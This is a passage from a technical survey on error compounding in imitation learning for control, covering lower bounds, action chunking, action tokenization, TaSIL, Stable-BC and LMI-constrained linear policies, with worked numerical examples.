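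Random policies can still make rare but very large errors. With ρ = 1.1, the coin-tossing policy has less than a 0.1% chance of missing zero for ten steps, but if it does, the deviation grows about 2,700-fold. Another theorem covers policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness may also depend on the state, under a mild condition on how they spread their actions. Under an error measure that gives extra weight to rare large errors, the error again grows exponentially, up to a level that shrinks more slowly than the demonstration error as data increases.

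These escapes are relevant to two popular designs in robot learning. A diffusion policy (Chi et al., 2023) produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. Action chunks, used for fine two-handed manipulation (Zhao et al., 2023), give the policy a kind of memory, because most actions in a chunk depend on a state several steps old. Engineers often justify both designs on the grounds that human demonstrations vary, as when one person passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. The lower bound suggests that both designs may help even when a single deterministic expert produced all the data.

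Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of their hard but open-loop stable system. The expert keeps one coordinate at zero, and they measured how far that coordinate drifted under each policy. Errors compounded strongly under behavior cloning with squared error. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time led to less drift, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced it further.

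Zero inputs and random inputs initially caused larger errors than the learned policies, but those errors did not accumulate, and over longer runs both kinds of input outperformed every learned policy. This comparison covers only the coordinate that the expert holds at zero, so it does not mean that zero inputs imitate the expert. It does show that feedback from the learned policies caused the errors to grow, since the system settles without that feedback. Measuring error on held-out demonstrations, the usual check during training, would have missed the problem because that error fell as cloning continued, while the error in actual runs rose.

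### Unstable dynamics

The escapes above rely on special features of the systems. If the dynamics may be unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger bound that no choice of policy avoids. The expert still stabilises the system in closed loop, and the demonstration error can still be of order εₙ. Yet for any algorithm that sees only expert trajectories, some system in the family gives an extra cost of at least

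c · min{2ᵀ εₙ, 1}.

Even if the learned policy is allowed to be rough, random and able to remember the whole run, its error can double at every step, so ten steps can multiply it by about 1,000. The theorem requires enough state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, because with only a few, a policy can try one correction after another until one works.

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou) gives a physical example, a simplified one-dimensional model of a fusion plasma. Without control, small ripples in the plasma's density can grow exponentially. The expert applies an outside electric field that exactly cancels the plasma's own field, so the particles stream freely and the plasma's field decays exponentially.

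Xia, Li and Mou start the demonstrations with a ripple of a single wavelength, L. A shorter wavelength, L/2, is also unstable, but it never appears in the expert's electric field. They construct a policy that cancels the field at wavelength L, adds a tiny constant field of size ε at L/2, and does not respond to the plasma at L/2. Its squared demonstration error is proportional to ε², so it can be made arbitrarily small. In the closed loop, the field at L/2 grows as e^(0.257t), doubling about every 2.7 units of time until it reaches a size that does not depend on ε. Making ε ten times smaller delays reaching that size by only about 9 units of time.

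This theorem is weaker than the bounds above in one respect, because it shows only that a bad policy with a low training loss exists and does not rule out an algorithm that finds a better one. The simulations suggest that the problem also arises in ordinary training. Policies cloned from 400 and from 1,200 expert runs both became unstable, though the second did so later. A policy trained on 400 expert runs and then on 800 more from one round of DAgger-style labelling kept the electric energy much lower. It used 1,200 runs in total, as the second cloned policy did, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them.

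Xia, Li and Mou say the earlier exponential bounds apply when exponential stability is absent. This is true of the bound for unstable dynamics, but in the first bound both the dynamics and the expert's closed loop are exponentially stable.

### Demonstrations that vary in every direction

The two-system proof breaks down if x₁ varies in the demonstrations, because the expert's reaction to it then reveals which system is the real one. Simchowitz and colleagues turn this into a positive result for plain behavior cloning. It needs several conditions:

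- The expert's closed loop is exponentially δISS. The dynamics may be unstable in open loop.
- Both policies are deterministic, smooth and bounded, with limited slopes.
- After the first step, the expert's states at each time have a probability density that changes gradually within some convex region, and the chance of a state lying outside that region or very near its edge is at most η.
- The demonstration error e is already below a threshold set by this density.

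The extra cost is then at most

constant · T · (C/(1 − ρ))² · (e + √η),

where C and ρ are the stability constants of the expert's loop, and the constant grows with the number of state variables. The horizon enters as a factor of T instead of an exponential. Small average errors now limit the slope of the error too, because a smooth policy with the wrong slope would make visible mistakes on the neighbouring states that the data contain.

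Xia, Li and Mou find the same pattern in ordinary linear systems. If the expert's states vary in every direction by at least a fixed amount, a small enough cloning error guarantees that the learned linear policy is stable.

Good demonstrations often don't meet this condition because a skilled expert removes deviations too quickly for the data to show them, as in the one-number example. Adding noise to the expert's actions can create the missing variation when the actions can move the state in every direction.

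### Long enough chunks restore the guarantee

When the dynamics are stable in open loop, changing the policy can be enough to prevent exponential error growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove this for action chunking, where the policy observes the state, predicts ℓ actions, and executes all of them open loop before observing the state again.

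The theorem has three assumptions. The real dynamics f are exponentially δISS in open loop, with constants C and ρ. The policies have slopes of at most L. The predicted chunk is also what one would get by running some policy π̂ for ℓ steps inside some simulated dynamics g, where π̂ and g together form an exponentially δISS loop. The simulated dynamics do not have to resemble the real ones. If

ℓ > log(p(L, C)) / log(1/ρ),

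where p is a polynomial, then

(expected squared imitation gap, summed over T steps) ≤ K · (expected squared demonstration error, summed over T steps).

The gap here includes differences in both states and actions, and each step contributes at most 1. The constant K depends on L, C and ρ but not on T, so the exponential growth disappears.

Systems A and B show how this works. Suppose the learner has fitted the expert and the dynamics of System A, but the real system is B. The state has drifted to x₁ = δ with x₂ = 0. The first action in the chunk is the wrong correction, and it throws x₁ to −2.15δ. According to the learner's model the state is now zero, so all the remaining actions in the chunk are zero. System B settles on its own, and x₁ shrinks by about 5% a step until the chunk ends. A policy without chunks would have applied the wrong correction again at every step. The table gives the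 factor by which a deviation in x₁ changes over 32 steps:

| Actions per chunk | Factor over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion |
| 4 | 170 |
| 8 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.45 |

With 17 or more actions per chunk, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next, even though the learner has the wrong model and the wrong expert. Shorter chunks slow the growth but don't stop it. The required length depends on how quickly the system settles, and System B settles slowly.

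Few robots are stable in this sense when the input is motor torque. But in many manipulation setups, the policy outputs a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller makes the arm's state converge to it. With the target position as input, the arm and controller together form an open-loop stable system, even though the controller uses feedback internally.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on tool hanging, a difficult simulated manipulation task from the robomimic collection. They trained a deterministic expert that sees the full state, recorded 100 of its runs, and fitted networks that differed only in how many actions they predicted. They also varied how many of those actions the robot executed before observing again. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions had only a small, temporary effect.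 This matches the theory, in which a policy gains nothing by predicting a long chunk if it executes only the first action. It also counts against explanations based on hidden information or variety among human demonstrators, since the experiment had neither.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, chunking instead made performance collapse. This task has no low-level position controller and is unstable in open loop, so the result supports the view that stability matters.

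Other researchers dispute the mechanism. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older state. Delayed policies performed about as well, so the benefit cannot come from making fewer decisions. The paper also proves that, for smooth deterministic dynamics in general, errors with chunks of k actions can still grow on the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). For k = 8 and T = 64, this is about 43 million, far below the 2⁶⁴ possible without chunks, but the growth is still exponential in T. Zhang and colleagues' theorem avoids such growth by assuming open-loop stability, which *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* has since checked on manipulation tasks.

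### Why discrete tokens behave differently

A language model also produces a long sequence in which each output becomes part of the next input. It chooses each output from a finite list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training it to predict the next token is a form of behavior cloning. Yet *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives error bounds for this kind of imitation that do not grow exponentially.

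A learner can match a discrete choice exactly. In the first section's example, with 1,000 steps and independent mistakes at a rate of one in 10,000, about 90% of runs match the expert exactly. In a continuous system, however, the learner makes a small error at nearly every step, and the dynamics can then amplify it. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate why exact matches are difficult using functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can reduce the average error to about 1/n, but the probability that it gets a new value exactly right can still be zero.

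The argument limits how often a first mistake happens and assumes the worst about everything after it, so it does not show that language models recover from their mistakes. It also requires the set of candidate policies to contain the expert. The rate depends on whether the expert is deterministic or random. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) restates the bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With a finite set Π of candidates, the shortfall in total reward is of order T log|Π|/n for a deterministic expert and T√(log|Π|/n) for a random one. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. Human writing is closer to the random case, since the same opening can continue in many ways.

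### Turning robot actions into tokens

Some robot policies build on language-model designs and convert their actions into tokens. The simplest method, binning, divides the range of each motor command into intervals and replaces each command with a standard value for its interval. The learner can then match the expert's tokens exactly, but the executed action still differs from the expert's by up to some ε. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this rounding error can compound exponentially, just as other errors can.

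Cao and Xie work out when it does not. They assume that the dynamics are incrementally stable. The policy must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense: in two nearby states, it must be possible to pair up its random choices so that they almost always agree, or agree to within a small tolerance. An ordinary limit on the slope is not enough, because a deterministic policy with a modest slope still reacts to every small deviation. For a random expert that meets the stricter form of the condition, the shortfall in reward is at most of order

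T√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + T²ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. Leaving out constants, a task of 100 steps with ε = 0.001 has a rounding term of 10, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

For a deterministic expert with binned actions, the T² term disappears if the expert's slope L is small enough. If action errors of size r move the state by at most gr, and the smoothness condition has tolerance kε, Cao and Xie's requirement becomes gL < (k − 2)/(k + 1). For k = 5, this means gL < 0.5. This is again a small-gain condition, applied to the loop formed by the open-loop system and the expert's feedback.

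Some designers instead train a second network to choose a compact set of standard actions. Cao and Xie show that this can fail badly even with unlimited data. A learned set may be accurate on average over the demonstrations and still assign very different standard actions to two nearly identical expert actions. In one example, the expert is deterministic, the dynamics are stable and the average rounding error is of order ε, but the robot loses a constant amount of reward at every step however small ε is. In another, with Gaussian noise in the dynamics, the loss per step is of order 1/|log ε|, so reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a million only halves it. The expert's states have a positive density in both examples, so varied demonstrations do not prevent this failure. Binning avoids it because nearby actions always receive nearby standard values.

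Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not need the smoothness condition. The learner fits a model of the dynamics along with the policy. At run time, it starts from the real initial state, runs the policy inside the model, and executes the resulting actions on the real system without observing the state again. This is equivalent to a single chunk that lasts the whole task. The rounding term drops from T²ε to Tε, which matches their lower bound, but the learner needs a model that stays accurate for T steps. Cao and Xie acknowledge that such a model may be hard to learn and suggest using the method over shorter stretches.

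## Can the training loss teach the policy to return to the demonstrations?

The exponential lower bounds apply to learners that see only the expert's states and actions and do not know the dynamics. Two methods give the learner some of the missing information and otherwise change only the training loss. Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL, 2022) uses the derivatives of the expert policy, and Stable-BC (2024) uses the derivatives of the dynamics.

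With either kind of information, the learner could identify whether it faces System A or System B from the previous section. The demonstrations do not determine how the expert's u₁ changes with x₁, and that derivative is −1.2 on System A and 0.95 on System B. The dynamics identify the system directly.

### Matching slopes as well as actions

Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, treat the learned policy as a disturbed expert, so the imitation gap D depends on the action error Δ at the states the learned policy visits. They expand that error around the expert's states:

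|Δ(x̂(t))| ≤ |Δ(x*(t))| + |∂Δ(x*(t))| · D + terms of order D².

Here ∂Δ is the derivative of the action error with respect to the state, which is the difference between the two policies' slopes. Behavior cloning reduces the first term but does not constrain the second. The slope difference plays the role of L in the small-gain argument, and because the expansion evaluates it at the expert's states, training can measure and reduce it.

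For one demonstration, the TaSIL loss of order p is

ℓₚ = (1/(p + 1)) · Σ max over t of |∂ʲΔ(x*(t))|,  summed over j = 0, …, p.

With p = 0, this is behavior cloning with the largest error along the trajectory as its loss. Setting p = 1 adds the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every action with respect to every state variable, and p = 2 adds the second derivatives.

In the one-number example, starting from x = 0.01, the wrong-slope policy has a largest action error of 0.006 and a slope error of 0.6, so ℓ₁ = 0.303. The constant-error policy has a largest action error of 0.1 and a slope error of 0, so ℓ₁ = 0.05. The loss is now lower for the policy that does not diverge.

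In training, Pfrommer and colleagues sum the errors over time and weight each order of derivative separately. With the derivative weight of 0.01 from their robot simulations, the wrong-slope policy would again have the lower loss, averaging about 0.006 per step against 0.1 for the constant error. Further training would still move the slope towards −0.7, but a half-trained policy could have a low loss and be unstable.

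### What the theorem guarantees

The proof starts by assuming that the expert's closed loop is δISS with gain function γ, and that the learned and expert policies differ by at most γ⁻¹(ε) at every state within ε of the expert's trajectory. Then the learned policy stays within ε of that trajectory, by the same step-by-step argument as in the small-gain bound. The δISS condition only needs to hold for disturbances up to some size η, provided the action errors also stay below η.

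Training cannot check this condition at states outside the trajectory. It can match derivatives on the trajectory instead, because a smooth policy with the right action and slope at a point also gives nearly the right actions at nearby states.

For an expert whose gain is linear, γ(s) = gs, and policies whose slopes change by at most H per unit of distance, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that matching actions and slopes gives

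D ≤ 8g · (largest demonstration error),

provided the slope error is at most 1/(4g) and the demonstration error at most 1/(16g²H), with H taken as at least 1/g. For the scalar expert, g = 2, so the slope error may be at most 0.125. With H = 0.5, the demonstration error may be at most about 0.031. A learned policy with error 0.03 + 0.125x meets both limits and settles at 0.08, while the bound allows 0.48. This limit on the slope error is stricter than the small-gain condition's 0.5, but it only has to hold on the demonstrated states.

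### How many derivatives the expert's stability requires

The order p depends on how γ behaves for small inputs. If γ(s) falls faster than linearly, like s^(1+r) with r above 0, matching the actions alone is enough, and the gap is at most a constant times the demonstration error to the power 1 + r. If γ(s) falls like s^(1/r) with r at least 1, the theorem calls for derivatives up to order p, where p is r rounded down. The bound is then

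D ≤ μ · max over t and j ≤ p of ((2/j!) · |∂ʲΔ(x*(t))|)^(1/r),

where the constant μ depends on γ, and the errors must again be below thresholds set by the expert's stability and the smoothness of the policies. A linear gain requires slopes, while a gain like √s requires slopes and curvatures.

Plain cloning suffices in fewer cases than it may seem. In the one-number example, an action error of size s moves the next state by s, so γ cannot fall faster than linearly. The same is true of any system whose next state changes in proportion to small inputs.

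Keeping the gap below ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires on the order of ε^(−1/(1+r))/δ demonstrations in the faster-than-linear case and ε^(−r)/δ in the other case. Halving the gap takes twice as many demonstrations with a linear gain and four times as many with a gain like √s. Tu and colleagues had to constrain the learned policy to be stable to get their rates, but TaSIL avoids that constraint.

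These rates assume that the family of candidate policies contains the expert and that training drives the loss on the demonstrations to zero. Otherwise the statistical error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and any remaining training error may already exceed the theorem's thresholds. The underlying bound also multiplies the number of network parameters by a constant that Pfrommer and colleagues know only to be below a million. The result describes how the need for data scales, but an engineer could not use it to calculate how many demonstrations to record.

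### Tests of TaSIL

The first test was a ten-dimensional system with a gain function that Pfrommer and colleagues could set directly:

x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + 0.05 · γ(|v(t)|) · v(t)/|v(t)|,  with v(t) = h(x(t)) + u(t) and γ(s) = 5s^ν.

Here h is a fixed random neural network, and the expert cancels it exactly by playing −h(x). The experiments varied ν from 0.05 to 3 and used policies trained with p = 0, 1 and 2 on 20 trajectories of 100 steps each. The theorems cover values of ν above 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Average performance over ten random seeds, with 50 test runs each, began to deteriorate around these values. Matching more derivatives also substantially reduced the action error and the imitation gap. This is good evidence for the link between stability and derivative order, although the system was built to have the gain function in the theorem.

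Pfrommer and colleagues then ran experiments on simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They compared behavior cloning, DAgger and DART, each with and without the slope term. DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017) disturbs the expert with noise while it demonstrates, so that the data include recoveries. The experts were neural networks that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Every run lasted 300 steps, and each result was an average over five seeds.

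The slope term reduced the number of demonstrations needed on all the difficult tasks, whichever method it was added to. Cloning with the slope term nearly matched or exceeded plain DAgger and DART on every task, without running a half-trained policy or disturbing the expert. On Swimmer, where the expert is very robust, every method came close to the expert even with little data, except plain DAgger, whose early policies collected poor trajectories.

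The comparison uses equal numbers of trajectories, but each TaSIL trajectory contains much more information. The humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 actions, so each recorded state comes with 6,392 derivatives in addition to the 17 action values. The theorem also doesn't cover the robot tests, because it requires slopes that change continuously. The experts' networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their slopes jump at some states.

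### Where the expert's derivatives come from

If the expert is a neural network, automatic differentiation can compute its derivatives exactly. The method then resembles distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another. Pfrommer and colleagues trace derivative matching to work by Mitchell and Thrun in 1992, which did not address distribution shift.

An expert that can answer questions but offers no derivatives, such as a planning program, allows a finite-difference substitute. For each demonstrated state x, the engineer chooses small displacements dᵢ, asks the expert for its action at x + dᵢ, and trains the learned policy to reproduce the change:

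max over i of |[π*(x + dᵢ) − π*(x)] − [π(x + dᵢ) − π(x)]|.

If the displacements have size r and point along each state variable in turn, the slope error is at most M/r + rH, where M is the size of the matrix of bracketed mismatches. Shrinking r reduces the curvature term, rH, but increases the mismatch term, M/r.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested random displacements of size 0.01. One displacement per state was enough to match the full Jacobian on the walker and HalfCheetah, which each have 17 state variables. On Ant, which has 111 state variables, and on the humanoid, performance kept improving as the number of displacements increased from 1 to 50.

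A human demonstrator does not supply derivatives or reliable answers at nearby states. A driver gives one steering angle for the car's current state, and nobody can move the car a centimetre to the left and ask again with everything else unchanged. Human answers also vary. If a person's action had a standard deviation of 0.01 across attempts, a slope estimated from two answers at states 0.01 apart would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The theorem allows a slope error of 0.125 for the scalar expert, and reducing the standard deviation to that level would take about 128 repetitions.

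*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* still assumes that the expert's Jacobian is available, but uses it for more than a slope penalty. It computes the training loss over the worst-case distribution of states within a set distance of the demonstration, and labels those states by using the Jacobian to extrapolate linearly from the expert's action. TaSIL optimises performance only for the nominal system and has no safety term, so the paper adds one. It also pairs the policy with an adaptive controller.

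### Penalising an unstable learned loop

Stable-BC needs no derivatives from the expert, so it can learn from people. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, separate the robot's state x from the state y of its environment, for example the position of a paddle and the motion of a puck. The dynamics are

dx/dt = f(x, u) and dy/dt = g(x, y, u).

Take a demonstrated state (x, y) and a nearby state (x′, y′) that the robot might reach instead, and run the learned policy u = π(x, y) from both. Subtracting the two sets of equations and keeping only first-order terms gives

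d(x′ − x)/dt ≈ A₁(x′ − x) + A₂(y′ − y)
d(y′ − y)/dt ≈ A₃(x′ − x) + A₄(y′ − y),

where, with subscripts for derivatives,

A₁ = f_x + f_u π_x,  A₂ = f_u π_y,
A₃ = g_x + g_u π_x,  A₄ = g_y + g_u π_y.

The four blocks together form the Jacobian A of the error dynamics. Its eigenvalues σᵢ determine whether deviations grow. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, small deviations in the linearised system die out, and more negative values make them die out faster. The policy enters A through its slopes, so training can change the eigenvalues. Mehta and colleagues minimise

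Σ over the data [ |u − π(x, y)|² + λ Σ max(0, Re σᵢ(A)) ].

The first term of the loss is ordinary cloning. The second penalizes every eigenvalue with a positive real part, with a weight λ that the designer sets. Training for stability alone would not be enough, because a policy could achieve stability by stopping the robot before the task is done.

A continuous-time version of the scalar example is dx/dt = 0.2x + u with the expert u = −0.7x. For a rule u = kx, the Jacobian is 0.2 + k. The wrong-slope rule with k = −0.1 has a Jacobian of 0.1, so it is penalized. A rule with k = −0.21 has a Jacobian of −0.01 and is not penalized, although it takes about 69 time units to halve a deviation that the expert halves in 1.4. This rule's gain from action errors to the state is 100, compared with the expert's 2.

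The imitation gap can be as large as the learned loop's gain times the demonstration error, and Stable-BC does not limit that gain. Only the cloning term in its loss moves the policy's slope closer to the expert's.

### When the environment's dynamics are unknown

Engineers usually know how a robot's arm moves but not how a puck will bounce. The model-free version uses f but not g, so it can compute only A₁ and A₂. Mehta and colleagues penalise positive real parts in the eigenvalues of A₁, so that the robot's own deviations shrink, and penalise the size of A₂, so that changes in the environment have less effect on the robot. A₂ can't go to zero in a task like air hockey, because the policy would then not respond to the puck.

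They assume that the environment stays within a distance ε of what it was in the data and derive the bound

|x′ − x| ≤ (|A₂|ε/|A₁|) · (e^(|A₁|t) − 1)

once the effect of the initial deviation has died out. This bound grows exponentially with time even when A₁ is stable, because it uses only the size of A₁ and discards the sign of its eigenvalues. With A₁ = −0.5, it reaches about 44,000 · |A₂|ε after 20 time units, whereas solving the linear equation directly shows that the deviation never exceeds 2 · |A₂|ε. For a fixed stable A₁, a better derivation would therefore give a bound that does not grow.

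### Tests of Stable-BC

Mehta and colleagues compared Stable-BC with behavior cloning and CCIL (Ke and colleagues, 2024) in a driving simulation where an autonomous car and a simulated human both had to cross an intersection. CCIL learns a dynamics model from the demonstrations and uses it to generate additional training pairs. Each demonstration contained 20 state-action pairs. They tested the policies under the training conditions, with a human who ignored the car, and from starting positions outside the training region. Averaged over 100 trials, Stable-BC had a lower cost than behavior cloning and CCIL in all three settings. Combining Stable-BC with CCIL made almost no difference.

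Mehta and colleagues then tested the methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to cross a room with seven fixed obstacles. They used the model-based penalty because all the relevant dynamics were known. They trained each method ten times and flew 100 tests per trained policy, with random noise added to the actions. Stable-BC reached a given success rate with fewer demonstrations than either cloning or DART, even though only DART's data included recoveries from disturbances.

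In another experiment, a point robot saw its goal as a single white pixel in a 21-by-21-pixel image. A separately trained network compressed each image to ten numbers before the policy used it. Over 25 trials, the robot finished closer to the goal with Stable-BC than with behavior cloning trained on the same data.

In the air hockey experiment, ten people each demonstrated the task by controlling a real seven-joint arm for about two and a half minutes, producing roughly 3,000 state-action pairs per person. Mehta and colleagues trained separate policies on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's data and tested each policy ten times, counting consecutive hits up to a maximum of 25. Stable-BC made significantly more hits than cloning at all three amounts of data (F(1,9) = 19.03, p < 0.05 for the overall effect of method). Stable-BC did almost as well with 120 seconds of one person's data as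 with 1,200 seconds from all ten people combined. Cloning caught up when trained on the combined data.

Stable-BC also changed direction less often per hit, and this difference remained with 1,200 seconds of data. Part of the benefit may come from smoother policies rather than from stability itself. The policy sets the paddle's velocity directly, so dx/dt = u and A₂ is the slope of the policy with respect to the puck's measured position. Penalising this slope makes the arm less sensitive to small tracking errors. The experiment had no comparison policy with only a smoothness penalty, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

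### What each method needs to know

| | TaSIL | Stable-BC, model-based | Stable-BC, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the expert | Actions and derivatives, or answers at nearby states | Actions | Actions |
| Information about the dynamics | None | Robot and environment | Robot only |
| Stability assumption | Expert's loop is δISS | None on the expert | Environment stays within ε of the data |
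| Theoretical result | Bound on the imitation gap when the errors are small enough | Local stability where the eigenvalue condition holds | Bound on the robot's deviation in the linearised system |

TaSIL suits an engineer who wants to copy a large network or a slow planner into a faster policy and can query the original at will, while Stable-BC suits human demonstrations on a robot whose own dynamics are well understood. TaSIL has the stronger theorem because it connects the training loss to the trajectory the robot will follow, but the theorem's thresholds depend on the expert's γ, which the engineer rarely knows.

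### Why a stability penalty is not a certificate

Training with a penalty lowers the penalty's value at the recorded states, but it does not prove that the desired property holds there or at other states. A certificate proves the property for every state in a stated region.

The penalty may not reach zero, because training also minimizes the cloning error. With a small λ, the policy with the lowest total loss can still have an unstable Jacobian at some states.

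Even if the training loss reaches zero, the policy can curve away between or beyond the data. In the discrete one-number example, let the demonstrations lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the learned policy be u = −0.7x + 50x³. On those states, the action error is at most 0.00005 and the slope error at most 0.015, so the policy looks excellent under either method. The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 50x(t)³. A run starting at 0.09 returns to zero, but one starting at 0.11 reaches about 33 within five steps.

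Matching the slope is enough if the slope error can't grow too much over the distance the policy might drift. If the slope error is b at the demonstrated states and changes by at most H′ per unit of distance, the small-gain condition holds out to a distance R when b + H′R < 0.5. For two straight-line policies, H′ is zero, so a good match at one state holds everywhere. For the cubic policy, the slope error is 150x², which stays below 0.5 up to |x| = 0.058, though the policy actually recovers from any |x| below 0.1. TaSIL's theorem handles curvature by also requiring a small demonstration error, which keeps R small.

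Checking eigenvalues can also fail when there are several state variables, because the Jacobian changes as the robot moves. Suppose that near one demonstrated state, deviations a and b follow da/dt = −a + 10b and db/dt = −b. Near another, they follow da/dt = −a and db/dt = −b + 10a. All eigenvalues are −1 at both states, so the penalty is zero. But if the trajectory keeps alternating between the two states, spending half a time unit near each, deviations grow about tenfold per time unit. Contraction rules this out because it measures deviations with one M(x) along the whole trajectory, whereas Stable-BC checks each state separately.

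An engineer can turn point checks into a certificate by also bounding how quickly the closed loop's slope changes. If the slope is at most 0.8 in size at every checked state, changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state in the region is within 0.05 of a checked one, then the slope is at most 0.8 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 in size throughout the region. Ten checks are enough on an interval of length 1, but with ten values per variable, a system with the walker's 17 state variables would need 10¹⁷ checks.

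## Can stability be imposed as a constraint on the learned feedback law?

A penalty in the training loss, like Stable-BC's, checks stability at the recorded states, and certifying stability from those checks can take an infeasible number of points. Linear systems avoid this problem. If the dynamics are x⁺ = Ax + Bu and the policy is u = Kx, the closed loop is x⁺ = (A + BK)x, and one condition on A + BK determines stability for every state, so an engineer can require stability before accepting a policy.

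In the one-number example, the feedback law u = kx gives the closed loop x⁺ = (1.2 + k)x, which is stable for k between −2.2 and −0.2. Suppose noise in the recorded actions puts the best-fitting slope at −0.1. The squared error is a parabola in k, so the constrained fit picks the allowed value nearest to −0.1, which is just below −0.2. With that slope, the state barely shrinks at each step.

The engineer can require a margin. Suppose the coefficient 1.2 is only an estimate, the true value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, and the state should shrink by at least 10% per step in every case. Then 1.3 + k can be at most 0.9 and 1.1 + k must be at least −0.9, so k must lie between −2.0 and −0.4. The fit now gives k = −0.4, which multiplies the state by 0.8 per step if the coefficient is 1.2. This still differs from the expert's −0.7 because the constraint excludes bad policies but adds no information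 about the expert.

A stable learned loop does keep the imitation gap within its gain times the demonstration error. For k = −0.4, that gain is 5.

These constraints depend on knowing the dynamics matrices A and B. In their lower bound, Simchowitz and colleagues use two systems that produce the same demonstrations, but no smooth policy that fits those demonstrations stabilises both. A constraint built on the wrong system would therefore pick a policy that doesn't stabilise the real one.

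### From a stability condition to a linear matrix inequality

With one state variable, the allowed slopes form an interval. With more variables, the set of stabilising matrices K can have an awkward shape. Take two state variables with x⁺ = u, and two policies

K₁ = [0, 10; 0, 0] and K₂ = [0, 0; 10, 0],

where a semicolon starts a new row. Either policy sends every state to zero within two steps. But their average, [0, 5; 5, 0], multiplies the state (1, 1) by 5 at every step. The set of stabilising policies is therefore not convex, which means that a straight line between two members can leave the set. Solvers can reliably find the best point of a convex problem, but on a non-convex one they may stop at a poor solution.

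A Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx leads to a better description. It proves stability if P is positive definite (written P ≻ 0) and

P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) ≻ 0.

This condition multiplies the unknowns P and K together, so it is not convex either. A standard change of variables fixes this:

1. Let Q = P⁻¹ and multiply the condition by Q on both sides. This gives Q − Q(A + BK)ᵀQ⁻¹(A + BK)Q ≻ 0.
2. Let L = KQ, so that (A + BK)Q = AQ + BL. The condition becomes Q − (AQ + BL)ᵀQ⁻¹(AQ + BL) ≻ 0.
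3. Apply the Schur complement, a rule that replaces an expression containing an inverse with a larger matrix. The result is [Q, AQ + BL; (AQ + BL)ᵀ, Q] ≻ 0, with Q ≻ 0.

Every entry is now linear in Q and L, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Its solution set is convex, and the engineer recovers the policy as K = LQ⁻¹. The change of variables excludes no solutions, since each pair (P, K) corresponds to exactly one pair (Q, L).

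Of the two policies above, K₁ satisfies the inequality with Q = diag(200, 1) and K₂ with Q = diag(1, 200). Averaging the two pairs (Q, L) instead of the policies gives K ≈ [0, 0.05; 0.05, 0], which is stable. In the one-number example, the inequality reduces to −2.2q < l < −0.2q, where q and l are the scalar versions of Q and L. This region is a wedge in the (q, l) plane, and dividing by q gives back the interval −2.2 < k < −0.2.

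The same inequality can also enforce margins. Replacing the lower-right Q with 0.81Q requires V to fall to at most 81% of its value at each step, so distance measured as √V shrinks by at least 10%. The inequality is also linear in A, so imposing it with the same Q and L at both ends of a coefficient's range guarantees that it holds for every value in between. With ten uncertain coefficients, however, it must be imposed at 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of end points.

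### Fitting a policy under the constraint

Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, used this inequality to constrain behavior cloning. Substituting K = LQ⁻¹ makes the constraint convex, but the squared error |Kx − u|², which is convex in K, is not convex in Q and L. They tried two algorithms for the resulting problem.

Projected gradient descent starts from a pair (Q, L) that satisfies the inequality. It takes a gradient step on the loss, then solves a convex problem to find the nearest pair that satisfies the inequality. The resulting K always stabilizes the model.

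The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) keeps K as a separate unknown and gradually enforces L = KQ. It fits K with Q and L held fixed, solves a convex problem for Q and L with K held fixed, and then updates the multipliers to penalize any remaining mismatch more heavily. If it stops before the mismatch reaches zero, the inequality guarantees stability for the gain LQ⁻¹ but not for K, so the engineer should check the eigenvalues of A + BK separately.

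The number of unknowns in Q and L depends on the number of state variables. A system with four states and two actions has 18 unknowns. One with the simulated humanoid's 376 state variables and 17 actions would have 77,268, even if its dynamics were linear.

### Allowing for model error with the H-infinity norm

An engineer often knows roughly how large the model error is but not what form it takes. Havens and Hu write it as an extra input v that depends on a signal z through an unknown rule Δ:

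x⁺ = Ax + Bu + B₁v,  z = C₁x + D₁₂u,  v = Δ(z).

The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is its largest possible gain from v to z when the system starts at rest and the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares over time. It also equals the largest factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. By the small-gain condition, if this norm is below γ, the loop is stable for every Δ with a gain of at most 1/γ. The requirement is again an LMI:

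[Q, AQ + BL, B₁, 0; ∗, Q, 0, (C₁Q + D₁₂L)ᵀ; ∗, ∗, I, 0; ∗, ∗, ∗, γ²I] ≻ 0,

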